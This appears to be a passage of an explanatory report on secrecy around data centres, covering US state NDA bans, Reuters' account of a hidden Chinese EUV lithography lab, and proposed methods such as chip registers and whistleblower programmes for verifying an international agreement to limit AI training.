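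The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) prohibits state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing non-disclosure agreements that hide large data centres from the public. WBOC, a local broadcaster, reported that the bill would make such agreements "void and unenforceable", so an official who had signed one could answer questions without fear of a lawsuit. The state Senate approved the bill by 20 votes to 0 and the House by 37 to 3, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026).

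Other states have taken weaker measures. The North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026) describes laws in Florida and Oklahoma that limit how long developers can stay hidden. Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) notes that the Florida law does not ban NDAs with state agencies. In Oklahoma, a developer that misses the deadline for telling its neighbours faces a fine of $1,500 a day, according to Murphy's *Ratepayer Protections Signed Into Law*. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026) reports progress towards an NDA ban in New Jersey.

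| State | What the measure does | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Bars public bodies from signing NDAs on data centres of 100 megawatts or more | Passed in June and awaiting the governor's signature in July |
| Pennsylvania | Bars agencies under the governor from using NDAs on data-centre projects | Governor's ban, August |
| Florida | Allows NDAs, but makes development agreements public after 12 months | Law |
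| Oklahoma | Makes users of 75 megawatts or more tell neighbours and local officials within 60 days of buying land | Law |
| New Jersey | Would bar NDAs that keep proposed data centres from public review | Passed the Senate in October |

The Pennsylvania ban does not cover most local officials, who often make the zoning decisions. A broader bill had passed the state's House but not yet had a Senate vote when Spotlight PA (2026) reported on it in August. It would withhold a sales-tax exemption from data centres whose developers had signed NDAs with state or local agencies. Proposals in Michigan and Ohio would fine offenders up to $1,000, a small sum for a project worth billions, though Ohio's would also cancel the agreement.

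A ban like Delaware's would have allowed the senators in Rapides Parish to answer McManus's questions in 2025, but it would not have required them to. Oklahoma's law does require disclosure, but a developer can wait until it owns the land. Neither measure would guarantee residents a say before officials make a deal.

Opponents think the problem is too small for a new law. Beach (2026) reports in *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* that Governor Kelly Armstrong joined business groups in September in opposing a ban in North Dakota. The senator who knew of only one NDA in the state called the bill an overreaction. Her count may be right, but NDAs are hard to count because they often stay secret until someone requests the records.

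Some companies have acted faster than the legislatures. Microsoft said in March that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, and Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on a congressional committee questioned the practice. OpenAI made a similar pledge the week of the November elections, but kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena notes that these pledges do not always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

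### False names in Shenzhen

Applied Digital kept a building secret from its future neighbours for less than two years. In December 2025, Reuters described a Chinese project that hid its staff from one another.

The project aimed to build a machine that prints circuits onto chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Makers of the most advanced AI chips depend on such machines, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China.

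According to Reuters, a team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could produce the ultraviolet light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei coordinated the companies and state institutes involved.

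One engineer who had worked at ASML received a generous signing bonus and an identity card with a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who also had false names, and managers told him to use those names at work. A second source confirmed the false cards and said they were meant to hide the recruits' identities from other workers in the building. Both said that nobody outside was to know what the team was making or that they were there.

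The false names hid the specialists' identities, because a worker who learned a specialist's real name could look up their career at ASML and guess what the laboratory was for. Former colleagues recognised one another by sight, so the managers had to rely on them to keep up the pretence.

The Chinese government had announced many times that it wanted the country to make its own advanced chips. This public goal explained why China was hiring chip engineers and funding laboratories, but did not reveal how far this particular machine had progressed. The Soviet government's 1974 edict on biotechnology had given its weapons institutes similar protection.

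Reuters relied on people it did not name, so outsiders can't easily check details such as the identity cards. The machine's success would be easier to judge, because engineers could take apart any chips it made to work out how they were manufactured. If the machine succeeds, it will also weaken one of the main proposed methods for finding secret AI projects, which depends on a few companies controlling the supply of advanced chips.

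### Counting chips instead of testing stories

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to find projects that a government or company had hidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, neither of which trusts the other. The draft would ban training that uses more than 10^24 calculations and require approval for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

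At half its maximum speed, an H100 chip does roughly 5 × 10^14 calculations a second. Sixteen of them would need about four years to reach the banned total, whereas 100,000 would reach it in under six hours. The coalition could therefore tolerate small collections of chips but would need to find every large one.

Its investigators would begin with records of who made, sold and bought the chips, and would require owners to declare the chips they had. They would compare these declarations with electricity use, satellite images and reports from intelligence agencies and informants. If the declarations did not match the other evidence, they could inspect the site.

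An investigator using this method would not have to disprove a cover story first. A reporter might spend months trying to show that nobody forecasts weather at the invented weather centre. An inspector would instead check whether the chips in the building are in the register and whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. Even if a real weather service ran on a tenth of the machines, the inspector would still find the other nine-tenths unexplained.

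*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as inspectors do under nuclear agreements. A "neither confirm nor deny" response would then count against whoever gave it, so silence would also be less useful than it was to the CIA or the officials in Boyce.

Secret AI sites are harder to find because companies also hide their ownership of harmless sites for commercial reasons. If most Virginia localities with data centres have signed NDAs, an investigator can learn almost nothing from an NDA there about whether a site is part of a secret AI project. A register of chips would help inspectors tell whether a company is hiding from them or only from its competitors, as long as companies could declare their chips to the inspectors in confidence.

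### How well it might work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a report led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, draws on 18 expert interviews and considers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It describes six main verification methods, or "layers". One relies on security features built into chips. Two would use separate devices, either to copy the data passing between chips or to measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies.

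The report rates these methods in words and is frank about their weaknesses:

| Method | What it could reveal | Limits that its proponents admit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Chips that a maker sold but no owner has declared | Become less useful if many more companies can make the chips |
| Power sensors | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Unsolved technical problems, and inspectors must install the sensors first |
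| Satellite images | Buildings that look like data centres | Less robust than the six layers, so only a supplement |
| Intelligence agencies | Plans, purchases, hiring and messages | Unclear effectiveness, and other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Whistleblowers | What a hidden site is for | Unclear effectiveness, which depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
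| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Unclear effectiveness, which depends on how well staff can lie |

The report concludes that states could eventually become confident that others were complying, and that each layer could provide meaningful evidence by itself. But it says the chip features and separate devices will probably be too easy to defeat for states to rely on them until researchers solve several problems. The methods based on people could start sooner, with relatively little preparation.

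It calls the six layers "largely independent", which would mean that one method can often catch what another misses. Suppose, for illustration, that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies each have a 50% chance of exposing a hidden project. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. But all three depend partly on how loyal and frightened the staff are. A government that can keep its engineers from talking to a hotline may also be able to prepare them for an interview, so the combined chance would probably be lower.

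Another weakness of intelligence findings is that publishing the evidence could expose its source. If the United States accused China of running a secret data centre, other countries might reasonably ask to see that evidence. An inspection is the best way to settle such an accusation. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But no country has ever used that power, so nobody knows how it would work against an unwilling government.

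### Projects too small to see

Searching for chips works best against large training runs. Scher does not know of any method that could reliably find every group of eight H100s in the world, and calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. The draft agreement's limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce, because a group slightly over the limit would be almost as hard to find. A group that small could not quickly train a banned model, but researchers could use it to look for better methods.

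Scher gives two reasons this gap may matter less than it seems. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team would eventually need more chips to test them, which would make the team easier to detect. Scher also expects that making the research illegal would reduce the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. That estimate is an informal guess, and it depends on whether people and investors think the authorities would catch them.

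There are also fairly few people to watch. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter most to advanced AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, far fewer than the half a million people who worked on the atomic bomb. Intelligence agencies might notice if several of these researchers moved to the same city. Watching researchers will become less useful if AI systems take over their work, because the systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people.

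As long as projects still need people, informants may be the best way to learn about sites that leave few physical traces. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels and rewards modelled on an American programme for reporting financial crimes. That programme pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which could matter a great deal to an engineer in a closed laboratory who may be able to leave the country, but only without relatives.
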